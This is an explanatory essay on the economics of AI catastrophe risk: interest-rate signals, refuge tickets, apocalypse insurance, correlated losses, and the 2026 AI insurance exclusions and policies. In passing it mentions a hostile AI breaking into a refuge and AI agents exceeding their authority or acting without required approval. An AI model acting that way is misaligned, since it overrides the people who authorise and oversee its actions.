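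Chow and colleagues argue against betting on share prices, because good and bad outcomes from AI push them in opposite directions. Even very fast growth might lower share prices, because it would raise the interest rate at which investors discount future profits. They recommend betting that real interest rates will rise, most simply by shorting long-term government bonds. A rise of three percentage points would cut the price of a fund of long-dated, inflation-linked US bonds by about 60%. This bet also fails if the catastrophe arrives before other investors notice the danger. Borrowing at today's rates and spending the money immediately, for example on AI safety research, works whether or not they notice in time.

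### Interest rates as a signal

If many people wanted to borrow for these reasons, interest rates would already be higher. Chow and colleagues use this to ask what investors as a whole believe. Their starting point is a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule. With extinction risk written separately, it is

r = ρ + δ + θ·g.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. People who may be dead next year have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be rich. Both effects reduce lending, which raises the rate. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%.

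Their more careful version uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gives AI as consequential as the industrial revolution a 2% to 4% chance of arriving in each year up to 2052. It assumes that such AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise brings 30% growth. The model predicts a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if no such AI is coming. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, so they concluded that investors were not expecting AI of this kind soon. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the rate at 2.75%, the highest for at least 20 years but still within the historical range. He thinks this rules out any strong expectation of 30% growth in the near future, though he concedes that an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect.

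The model is much less useful for estimating extinction risk. Raising the chance that the new AI kills everyone from 0 to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A sharp rise in interest rates could therefore mean that investors expected either abundance or extinction. There is also little direct evidence that extinction risk affects rates, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there expected to live longer, saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

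Several objections to the argument that transformative AI would raise interest rates concern growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, for example, money may stay as valuable to them as before, and they will go on saving. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the argument, accepts this exception but points out that extinction risk would still raise rates. The effect also depends on who gains from growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose model has growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, AI enriches shareholders, while those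 who hold safe bonds fear for their wages and save more.

Fear of extinction raises interest rates, but fear of a survivable catastrophe lowers them because people save more. If investors came to fear both an AI-caused depression and human extinction, the two effects could cancel, so rates would not reveal either fear. Investors may also have given extinction little thought. Chow and colleagues answer that anyone who spotted such an oversight could make a great deal of money, which should correct prices. That argument is more convincing for growth than for extinction, since a trader who is right about extinction may never get paid.

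The newest evidence doesn't fit the simple theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) studies American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields, the annual returns on the bonds, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus moving their date for general AI earlier. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should have risen if that news had made investors expect faster growth or likelier extinction.

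Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release cut the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or lowered expected growth by half as much. An extreme outcome here means extinction or an abundance so complete that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi find these magnitudes surprisingly large and doubt the model's assumptions. They also tested whether beliefs about extinction could fully explain the movements in bond prices. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond both lose all value in an extinction, so a change in its probability moves their prices in the same proportion and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The ratio did change for longer bonds, so something besides extinction beliefs must have affected their prices.

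Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that investors expect AI to improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found that the cost of insuring against a US default changed little, which counts against this explanation. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anybody can download and run. The sample is small, at thirty dates in three eventful years, and the result can lose statistical significance if two or three dates are left out. It does suggest that investors react to AI news, but nobody can yet use that reaction to estimate the probability of extinction.

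### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson proposes refuge tickets, which buyers would also pay for before the catastrophe. A ticket's price depends on both the chance of needing it and the value of a place in the refuge, so the price alone isn't enough to estimate either.

Comparing the prices of two tickets avoids this problem. Suppose an ordinary ticket costs $100, and a ticket that is valid only if some company has released an AI system able to do AI research unaided costs $60. If a place is worth the same either way, traders think that 60% of the danger lies in futures with such a release. If they also think a release has a 20% chance of happening, they believe the danger is six times as high if it happens as if it doesn't. A regulator would find that ratio useful even without knowing the absolute risk.

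The method covers only disasters that a refuge can withstand. It suits a pandemic better than a hostile AI, which might cut off the refuge or break into it. Growing fear of such an AI could even lower the price of tickets, because buyers would expect the refuge to fail.

### Apocalypse insurance

The contracts so far are between willing parties, but Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, considers people who never agreed to bear the risk. In his post *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, he argues that a company that endangers other people's lives should have to buy their consent, just as a factory should pay for poisoning its neighbour's air. Since nobody could be paid after an extinction, developers would have to pay everybody on Earth in advance. Riskier behaviour would cost more, and a company that couldn't pay would have to stop.

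If everyone would accept $1 to bear a one-in-a-million chance of death, a developer whose system posed that risk to all eight billion people would owe $8 billion. At a risk of one in 10,000, it would owe $800 billion, so it would gain a great deal by making the system safer. Soares proposes letting companies pay partly with a share of the value their technology creates. These shares would be worthless after an extinction, but holders who expected one could sell their shares immediately to someone more optimistic. He does not expect any government to adopt the scheme, and favours a state-enforced international shutdown of AI development.

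One commenter objected that a contract that pays out in advance isn't insurance. That is correct, because nobody pools a risk and no money moves from the good state to the bad one. The payment is compensation for exposure to danger, and the developer never gets it back if the world survives. But the incentive matters more than the name. The scheme encourages developers to spend on self-protection, just as an insurer encourages homeowners to be careful by inspecting their houses and charging careful owners less.

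Deciding on the probability is a bigger problem. Soares suggests that large real-money prediction markets might supply it, but a contract that pays only after extinction is worthless whatever the risk, and the price of one that pays beforehand also reflects impatience, default risk and bargaining. At $1 per person for each one-in-a-million risk, the €10,000 lender's estimate of one in ten million would mean a bill of $800 million for a year. An estimate of 10% would mean $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Some official body would have to choose the probability, and the size of the bill would depend on its choice.

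Some people might refuse any price. Set the utility of being dead at zero, and let U(W) be the utility of being alive with wealth W. The smallest acceptable payment C satisfies

(1 − p)·U(W + C) = U(W).

If money can raise utility only up to some ceiling Ū, no payment is enough once p reaches 1 − U(W)/Ū. Someone already at 90% of the ceiling will refuse any risk of 10% or more. Richer people are closer to the ceiling, so they refuse smaller risks. The commenter who objected to the name wrote that they would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million now, but not for any sum if they already had $50 million. One such person could veto a project that everyone else had accepted.

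Soares would probably not mind, since he thinks developers should stop if they can't pay. But his argument rests on consent, and a rule that requires everyone's consent amounts to a ban on any risk that even one person finds unacceptable. A court or a government could avoid the veto by setting the price itself. People would then receive money for a danger they had refused, and the payment would be closer to a fee that a state charges developers.

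## Why worldwide losses are hard to pool even when people survive

Insurance against a survivable catastrophe is possible in principle, because survivors would need money and there would still be goods to buy. But it is hard to supply, because an insurer can pay the few customers who have a terrible year only if the others have a normal one, and a worldwide catastrophe gives nearly everyone a terrible year at once. Insurers call losses correlated when a shared cause tends to make them strike many policyholders together.

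### What a pool can and cannot do

Suppose an insurer sells n identical policies. Let σ be the standard deviation of the claim on each one, the usual measure of how far a quantity strays from its average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two claims, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always come together. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, adds up each policy's own variance and a further term for every pair:

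n·σ² + n(n − 1)·ρσ².

Dividing the total by n gives the average claim per policy, and the standard deviation of that average is

σ·√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)·ρ).

If the claims are independent, ρ is zero and the expression becomes σ/√n, which shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds policies. If ρ is above zero, the spread stays above σ√ρ however many policies the insurer sells. A pool with correlation ρ is therefore never steadier than a pool of 1/ρ independent policies.

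The table shows the standard deviation of the average claim when each policy has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. The expected claim is $10,000 in every cell.

| Correlation | 100 policies | 10,000 policies | 1,000,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,950 | $995 | $99 |
| 0.01 | $14,000 | $10,000 | $9,950 |
| 0.1 | $32,900 | $31,500 | $31,500 |
| 1 | $99,500 | $99,500 | $99,500 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between policies removes nearly all the benefit of going from 10,000 policies to a million. Correlations of about that size are common. Flood claims in different American counties have an average correlation of about 0.04, so an insurer covering thousands of similar counties would have results about as erratic as an insurer covering 25 unrelated counties.

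### Ten thousand policies

In the middle column, 10,000 policies produce expected claims of $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, their total has a standard deviation of about $10 million, and $130 million covers the claims in all but one or two years in a thousand. The insurer collects $100 million in fair premiums and needs another $30 million of risk capital, the money it must hold to pay claims in a very bad year.

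If all the claims instead share one cause, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. The expected loss is still $100 million, but the risk capital needed to pay every claim rises from $30 million to $9.9 billion. An insurer that still held only $130 million would pay its customers 1.3 cents on the dollar.

Investors charge for risk capital. *Reinsurance Market Dynamics* (2026), a report from the insurance broker Aon, puts reinsurers' cost of equity at 8% to 10% a year and their ordinary investment yield at just under 4%. Reinsurers are the companies that insure insurers, and their customers have to make up the difference of about five percentage points. On $30 million of capital, that adds $150 to a fair premium of $10,000. On $9.9 billion, it adds $49,500, so the customer pays almost six times the fair premium for the same expected payout.

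Few people would buy cover at six times the fair price. Someone with logarithmic utility and a 1% chance of losing half their wealth will buy none at more than about twice the fair price. At six times, they would buy some only if they stood to lose more than about 84% of their wealth. A market can therefore disappear even if every customer is risk averse and every insurer is honest.

Most catastrophes lie between the two extremes. If two-thirds of 1% of customers make a claim in nine years out of ten, and 4% do in the tenth, the average is still 1% and the correlation is only about 0.01, but the insurer owes around $400 million in the bad year. Two other features of disasters make losses even harder to pool, and Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, group them with these small correlations. The first is fat tails. Resources' *Are Catastrophes Insurable?* explains that when tails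 are fat, the worst event in 20 years is far worse than the worst in ten. The second is tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to coincide even when ordinary ones hardly do, as when an earthquake starts fires.

In simulations, 100 policies have losses that roughly follow the pattern of flood claims in Broward County, Florida, and total 200 units on average. To pay every claim in 99 years out of 100, an insurer needs 302 units if the losses are independent, 434 if their correlation is 0.04, and 737 if the correlation is the same but extreme losses also tend to coincide. Doubling the number of policies lowers the money needed per policy in the first two cases but does not change it in the third.

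An insurer could also pool over time, saving premiums from good years to cover a catastrophe. At a 4% return, $100 million a year grows to $10 billion in about 41 years, and there is a one-in-three chance that the catastrophe comes first. Jaffee and Russell (1997) argue in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risks* that institutions obstruct this kind of saving more than the risk itself does. American accounting rules did not let insurers earmark reserves for events that had not happened, the tax system treated the savings as profit, and large cash holdings attracted takeovers. Better rules would help more with hurricanes, which leave most of the economy intact, than with a catastrophe that also destroyed the value of the savings.

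### Borch's mutuality principle

The insurer with 10,000 policies could pass the $10 billion risk on in small shares to reinsurers and investors elsewhere, but a worldwide loss would hit them too. The Norwegian economist Karl Borch worked out what contracts can still achieve in that case.

Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, treated uncertainty as a commodity that insurers trade among themselves. His main result is now called the mutuality principle. *Risk Sharing with Asymmetric Info* states it as follows: in every efficient sharing of risk, meaning one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing, each person's final wealth depends only on total wealth. If houses burn, your final wealth should depend on how many burned in total, not on whether the fire hit your house or your neighbour's.

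Write x for the world's total wealth in some state, and y₁, y₂ and so on for what each person has after settling every contract. Contracts only move wealth between people, so

y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ = x.

If the world's total wealth falls from 100 to 70, insurance can change how the loss of 30 is shared, but the world still has only 70 to consume.

This limit also sets a price. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, shows that the premium for a claim z is the average, over all states, of

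z·u′(x),

where u′(x) is the value that the market as a whole puts on an extra unit of wealth when the total is x. A dollar costs more if it arrives when everyone is poor. With logarithmic utility, u′(x) is proportional to 1/x, so cover for the state with 70 costs 100/70, or about 1.4, times its odds. If that state has a 1% chance, fair odds would give 99 units in the catastrophe for each unit paid in normal times, while the market gives only about 69. This extra charge has nothing to do with insurers' offices, profits or risk capital.

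The fair price could not last, because everybody would want full cover at that price. Full cover would give them 99.7 in both states, but the world would have only 70 in one of them. The price has to rise until people want no more than the 70 available. The markup grows with the size of the loss and with people's dislike of risk. If total wealth fell to 10, cover would cost ten times the odds of the loss. If it fell to 70 but the value of an extra unit varied with 1/x⁴ instead of 1/x, cover would cost about 4.2 times the odds.

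Suppose two countries each have wealth of 50, and a catastrophe with a 1% chance would destroy 30 of the first country's wealth. Both have logarithmic utility and trade at the market price.

| | Normal times, no contract | Catastrophe, no contract | Normal times, contract | Catastrophe, contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50 | 20 | 49.79 | 34.85 |
| Country B | 50 | 50 | 50.21 | 35.15 |
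| World | 100 | 70 | 100 | 70 |

Country A gives up 0.21 in normal times and receives 14.85 in the catastrophe. Country B takes the other side, and both expect to be better off with the contract. If the catastrophe instead took 15 from each country, they would have no reason to trade, since each would already hold 35 of the remaining 70.

In the table, both countries lose 30% of their normal wealth. Borch shows that in general each participant bears a share of any additional loss in proportion to their risk tolerance, or willingness to bear risk. With logarithmic utility, risk tolerance equals wealth, so everyone loses the same percentage. A more cautious participant would bear less of the loss and pay the others for this in normal times. A participant who did not mind risk would bear the whole loss, but nobody is rich enough to be indifferent to the risk of losing 30% of the world's wealth.

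In Borch's model, everyone agrees about the probabilities. He thought this reasonable for reinsurers, who are supposed to hide nothing from each other. It is a poor assumption for AI catastrophes, since the people who made the end-of-the-world bets described earlier disagreed about the risk by a factor of millions. A contract between an optimist and a pessimist is partly a bet, so the optimist would sell more cover than the table implies and might be ruined if the catastrophe came, though their combined wealth would still be 70.

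Markets might also fail to divide the losses efficiently. In 1962 Borch concluded that participants who simply accept the market price will not in general reach an efficient division, and that they would have to negotiate. The 1985 model avoids the problem by letting the companies trade any contract they like. Real insurance contracts are far more limited, and a worldwide sharing agreement would probably involve governments bargaining with each other.

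### What insurance can still achieve

The first benefit is a fairer division. Without a contract, country A in the example keeps 20 and country B keeps 50, although neither did anything to deserve it. *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance* (1996) suggests organising this through two kinds of contract. Mutual insurance shares the losses that differ from person to person, such as a failed business. Separate securities that pay out in a particular state of the world deal with the losses that hit everybody. An insurer could then promise each customer an equal share of whatever the pool contains, rather than an amount that no pool could pay.

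Insurance also divides the loss faster. Contracts settle in advance who owes what, whereas uninsured victims may wait years for courts to assign blame or legislatures to agree on relief. Faster payment can preserve wealth too. Borch's model takes the 70 as given, but a solvent company that cannot meet this month's wages may close without a quick payout. The benefit depends on insurers having ready money. If they all had to sell shares and bonds at once to pay claims, they would push down the value of everyone else's savings.

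Insurers can also do damage by withdrawing cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly stopped offering cover. They cite as a precedent the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorism insurance collapsed, freezing construction projects and grounding aircraft. The estimate is a worst case and depends heavily on how the economy reacts, but it shows that insurers can affect the total loss by keeping cover available as much as by paying claims.

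### The criteria of insurability

Insurers judge risks by more than correlation. Baruch Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) set out nine criteria that researchers still use. The table compares house fires with a worldwide but survivable AI catastrophe.

| Criterion | House fires | Worldwide AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are random and independent | Largely | A single fault or attack could cause all of them |
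| The insurer can pay the largest possible loss | Yes | Only up to a point |
| The average loss per event is moderate | Yes | No |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Yes | There is no record |
| Customers cannot hide or worsen the risk much | Inspections help | Developers know more than insurers, and systems change quickly |
| The premium suits both sides | Yes | It may be several times the expected loss |
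| Cover limits are high enough to be useful | Yes | They would meet a small part of the loss |
| Cover is compatible with public policy | Yes | Only if it does not encourage carelessness |
| The law allows cover and settles who is liable | Yes | Liability is largely unsettled |

The conditions for insurability are matters of degree, and insurers cover plenty of risks that fall short on one or two. When data are missing, for instance, an insurer can estimate cautiously and charge extra for the uncertainty. In *Revised Risk Assessments and the Insurance Industry*, Kousky attributes the difficulty of insuring natural disasters to two problems, losses that cluster in one area and fat tails. The first problem is harder in a worldwide AI catastrophe, because an insurer with too many customers in Florida can spread its risk by selling policies in Japan, but it cannot do this when losses occur everywhere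 at once.

Some of the criteria conflict. An insurer can set a low limit on each policy so that it can afford the largest possible loss, but then the policy does little for the customer. Higher limits require the insurer to hold more capital, which raises the premium beyond what customers will pay.

### Losses of $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion

Reinsurers have a record $800 billion of capital worldwide, $144.5 billion of it from outside investors, according to an Aon estimate reported in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). Reinsurance News dates the figure to 30 June 2026 and reports growth of $15 billion over the previous six months. Other firms count capital differently. For the end of 2025, Gallagher Re's *Reinsurance Market Report* gives $648 billion, compared with Aon's $785 billion.

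Primary insurers, which sell directly to homes and businesses, hold more. Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026) puts the surplus of American property and casualty insurers at $1.30 trillion at mid-year. American regulators report $1.27 trillion for the end of 2025 in the NAIC's *2025 Annual Property and Casualty and Title Insurance Industries Analysis Report* (2026). The American figure includes reinsurers based in the United States, so adding it to Aon's $800 billion would count some money twice.

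For comparison, Verisk's *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Now Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually* (2026) estimates that insured losses from natural disasters would reach $477 billion in the worst year in 100 and $606 billion in the worst year in 250.

| Insured loss | Share of global reinsurance capital | Share of American insurers' surplus | Compared with natural disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
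| $100 billion | 13% | 8% | Less than an average year |
| $1 trillion | 125% | 77% | 1.7 times the worst year in 250 |
| $10 trillion | 1,250% | 770% | 17 times the worst year in 250 |

Insurers could pay $100 billion without much trouble. A claim of $1 trillion would exceed all reinsurance capital and leave many insurers insolvent, because the same money already backs their policies covering storms, earthquakes and lawsuits. They could not pay $10 trillion, which is more than four times the size of the global property and casualty market. *Global P&C insurance market sees efficiency, capacity and resilience* (Asia Insurance Post, 2025) puts that market at $2.4 trillion. Yet $10 trillion is under a tenth of what the world produces in a year, so a catastrophe could overwhelm every insurer and still leave the world economy much richer than in the example with 70.

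The table shows insured losses, which are usually much smaller than total losses. Verisk estimates that only about 38% of the economic losses from natural disasters are insured. At that rate, a $1 trillion catastrophe would lead to $380 billion in claims, less than in the worst natural-disaster year in 100. The industry could probably pay these claims, partly because it had insured so little of the loss. The victims would bear the other $620 billion themselves.

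Insurers' capital would also shrink just when they needed it, because they keep it in bonds and shares. After war with Iran broke out in February 2026, falling markets reduced some reinsurers' total investment returns for the quarter to almost nothing, according to Aon, although the war itself had led to few claims against them. A catastrophe that closed power grids or banks in many countries would increase an insurer's claims and reduce the value of its investments at the same time.

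World stock markets are worth more than $100 trillion, so some economists look to investors to take the risks that insurers cannot. Investors already do this on a small scale through catastrophe bonds, whose holders lose money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds now amount to more than $65 billion, and Aon explains that they attract investors because their returns do not move with other markets. That is true of bonds covering a Florida hurricane, but an AI catastrophe large enough to need $10 trillion would bring down share prices too. Because investors would lose money on the bonds when they could least afford it, they would ask for the higher price in Borch's model.

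### Nuclear accidents and great-power war

Insurers have mostly refused to cover worldwide risks. The standard American homeowners' policy, which the Insurance Services Office drafts, excludes any nuclear reaction, radiation or radioactive contamination, "whether controlled or uncontrolled or however caused", though it covers a resulting fire. It also excludes war, and treats the discharge of a nuclear weapon as a warlike act "even if accidental".

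The exclusions for ships and aircraft are more selective. Ordinary policies leave out war, but owners can buy separate war cover. The standard London clauses for ships' war cover exclude loss from "the outbreak of war (whether there be a declaration of war or not)" between any two of Britain, the United States, France, Russia and China. Airlines' war cover ends automatically when such a war starts, although an aircraft already in the air stays covered until it lands. It also ends after the hostile detonation of a nuclear weapon anywhere in the world.

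Insurers based that clause on how correlated the losses would be, more than on how dangerous the war was. Ships and energy plants suffered missile and drone damage in the conflict with Iran, and Aon reports claims for it on the war market. The clause did not apply because the United States is one of the five countries and Iran is not. A war between two of the five could destroy ships, ports and aircraft on several continents within days, and insurers could not charge enough beforehand to pay for it. Insurers can also recognise at once when the clause applies. If it depended on the size of the loss, nobody would know whether cover still existed until they had added up the damage.

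Nuclear accidents are insured differently. Ordinary policies exclude them, but victims can claim against the operator of the plant. According to Trout (2024), *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, United States law makes one party liable and caps the amount, and insurers combine their capital in a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which alone sells the liability cover. Making one party liable reduces correlation, because an accident leads to claims on one policy instead of on every supplier's. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without the cap. The insurers can afford to take part because they know the most they could lose. If losses exceed their share, the operators of all the country's reactors must each pay an extra premium, and Congress would have to deal with anything above the cap.

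A reactor accident starts in one place, and reactors in other countries usually keep running. AI failures may be less contained. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One fault could therefore reach policyholders in many industries and countries on the same day. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses.

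## What insurers cover and exclude for AI in 2026

Most of the insurance that businesses hold against AI losses comes from policies that never mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. For example, a policy may cover customer injuries or data theft, even though its drafters never considered that an AI system might cause them. Trout and colleagues report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. By agents they mean AI systems that plan and take actions, such as placing orders or moving money, with little or no human oversight.

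An article in the National Law Review identifies possible disputes over AI claims under each main type of policy. Commercial general liability insurance covers accidental injury and property damage caused by a business, and some other harms, such as defamation. An insurer could argue that harm from an AI system was not accidental because the business installed the system on purpose. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in professional work, but an insurer could argue that relying on an AI system's answer involves no professional judgement. Insurers may have written discrimination coverage on the assumption that a person decides whom to hire. A business with all three policies might not know whether any of them covers harm from its AI system until it makes a claim.

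Insurers know little about the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, quotes a finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. A business that tests its AI agents therefore pays the same premium as one that doesn't, so premiums give neither a reason to be careful.

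### The exclusion forms of January 2026

The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of Verisk, has written three forms that exclude generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images or code) from general liability cover. Insurers have been able to attach the forms to their policies since January 2026.

| Form | What it removes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI |
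| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, under the part of the policy for products sold and work completed |

Suppose a shop's chatbot defames a competitor and gives a customer dangerous advice about a ladder, and the customer falls. If the shop's policy includes CG 40 48, the insurer could refuse the defamation claim but might still pay for the customer's injury. The insurer could refuse both claims if the policy includes CG 40 47.

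The scope of these exclusions depends heavily on the words "arising out of". According to another National Law Review article, an insurer relying on that phrase doesn't need to show that AI was the only cause of the harm, so the dispute may be about how close the connection was. Some insurers have gone further than the standard forms. W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for several specialist liability policies, which CSIS quotes as applying to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover merely because the person suing them alleged that AI played a part.

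The available figures are for requests to use AI exclusions, and there seems to be no count of the policies that contain them. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests from the subsidiaries of large insurers. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026, or about 48 per state. An insurer that files in every state is counted each time. The same article describes the rollout as limited. AIG has permission to use the standard exclusions, but it told reporters that it adopts such forms automatically, and it has said that it has no current plans to apply them.

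Trade journalists describe faster change. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) wrote in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers hadn't checked theirs. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Her company aims to give underwriters the evidence they need to price AI, so she has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

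Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. Saini (2026) reported in October, in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, that chief executive John Doyle had warned they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh also told leading insurers that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Marsh represents buyers, so its opposition is unsurprising, but insurers that use the exclusions now risk losing customers to those that don't.

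### Policies that name AI

Other insurers, several of them from cyber insurance, are adding explicit cover for AI to their policies. CFC, a specialist insurer, introduced it in seven product lines in June 2026. Beazley asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before covering them. Cowbell already covers AI in a cyber policy for larger organisations and will sell a separate AI liability policy to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* lists what the new policy covers, including agents that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, misdirected payments, and the bill when an outsider hijacks a company's AI account.

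Policies that explicitly cover AI can still exclude the failures customers fear most. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a listed AI model used for its stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain, which may rule out most current AI models.

The amounts on offer are small. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and CSIS says specialist policies generally have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits from the impression that it is scarce, but brokers also say that cover for developers is in short supply. The one developer policy whose size has leaked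 is also small, with OpenAI reportedly covered for up to $300 million of emerging AI risks in October 2025.

Insurers keep limits low partly because they can't reliably estimate what a typical AI claim costs. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars when its chatbot invented a refund policy, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. An insurer can calculate a useful average from thousands of kitchen fires, but an average of these three amounts would be almost useless for predicting the next claim.

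### One model, thousands of claims

Insurers routinely sell large companies billions of dollars of property cover, so the size of a potential loss doesn't by itself explain the low limits for AI. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

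A simple calculation supports his view. Suppose the three companies whose models run more than 80% of deployments share that 80% equally, an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use AI, and a fault in one company's model costs each business using it $5 million. About 2,700 businesses would then claim a total of about $13 billion. Each claim would be well below the limits of today's specialist policies, so low limits alone would not protect the insurer.

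Businesses have always relied on shared suppliers, but AI adds to the risk that many businesses will be disrupted at once. Trout and colleagues compare AI agents with employees, who can also be tricked but do not all change their behavior on the same day. When a developer updates a model, every agent that runs on it changes at once. A software update caused this kind of disruption in 2024, when a fault in the security company CrowdStrike's release disabled computers around the world, at an estimated cost of tens of billions of dollars in the United States alone.

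Two businesses that use the same model can carry different risks. One might have a person approve every payment its agent makes, while the other lets the agent pay anyone without approval. Risk also differs between model developers. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from comparable models, the results varied widely by developer. An insurer could therefore reduce its exposure by insuring customers of different providers, but the dominance of three providers limits how much it can diversify.

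The simpler solution is for insurers to exclude losses from a model provider's failure, which could affect many customers at once. Trout and colleagues recommend this for now, but note that it works only if logs show where a failure began. The customer would then have to recover the money from the provider, whose contract usually prevents it. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, although OpenAI and several other providers protect customers against intellectual property claims. A business that pays OpenAI $100,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million through a fault in it could recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI, and nothing from an insurer that had excluded the fault.

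Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, makes a similar distinction between insurable and uninsurable AI losses in a paper summarised by Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He thinks insurers can cover operational errors with a clear cause and a limited cost, some liability claims, and cyberattacks that use AI. He thinks it is much harder to cover failures that strike many organisations at once, losses for which nobody is clearly responsible, and extreme events without precedent.

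### The July 2026 underwriting report

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, makes the most detailed case that this market can grow. It draws on surveys, public incident records, the history of earlier technologies, and some calculations by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which led the work.

One report estimates that AI incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while AI use grew by about 350% a year. Over two years that means four times as many incidents and about 20 times as much use, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. The report acknowledges that the data are noisy, cover a short period and lump together very different events. It also finds that the worst incidents are getting worse. In 2022 a typical case was Air Canada's chatbot inventing a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.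 If incidents become rarer but the worst ones cost more, an insurer could pay less in claims on average and still need more risk capital.

According to the report, private insurers could offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion, but are expected to offer almost none above that. Its worst case, a $100 billion disaster that ends up costing several trillion, is therefore well beyond the private market. The report spreads that loss of American output over five years and attributes it to businesses that stop adopting AI, government clampdowns, fleeing investors and the withdrawal of cover. It puts American losses at roughly $150 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and $20 trillion for the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments stepped in when terrorism insurance collapsed in 2001, and losses stayed far below the trillions. The several-trillion figure is a warning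 about what could happen if nobody intervened, and doesn't measure how likely that is.

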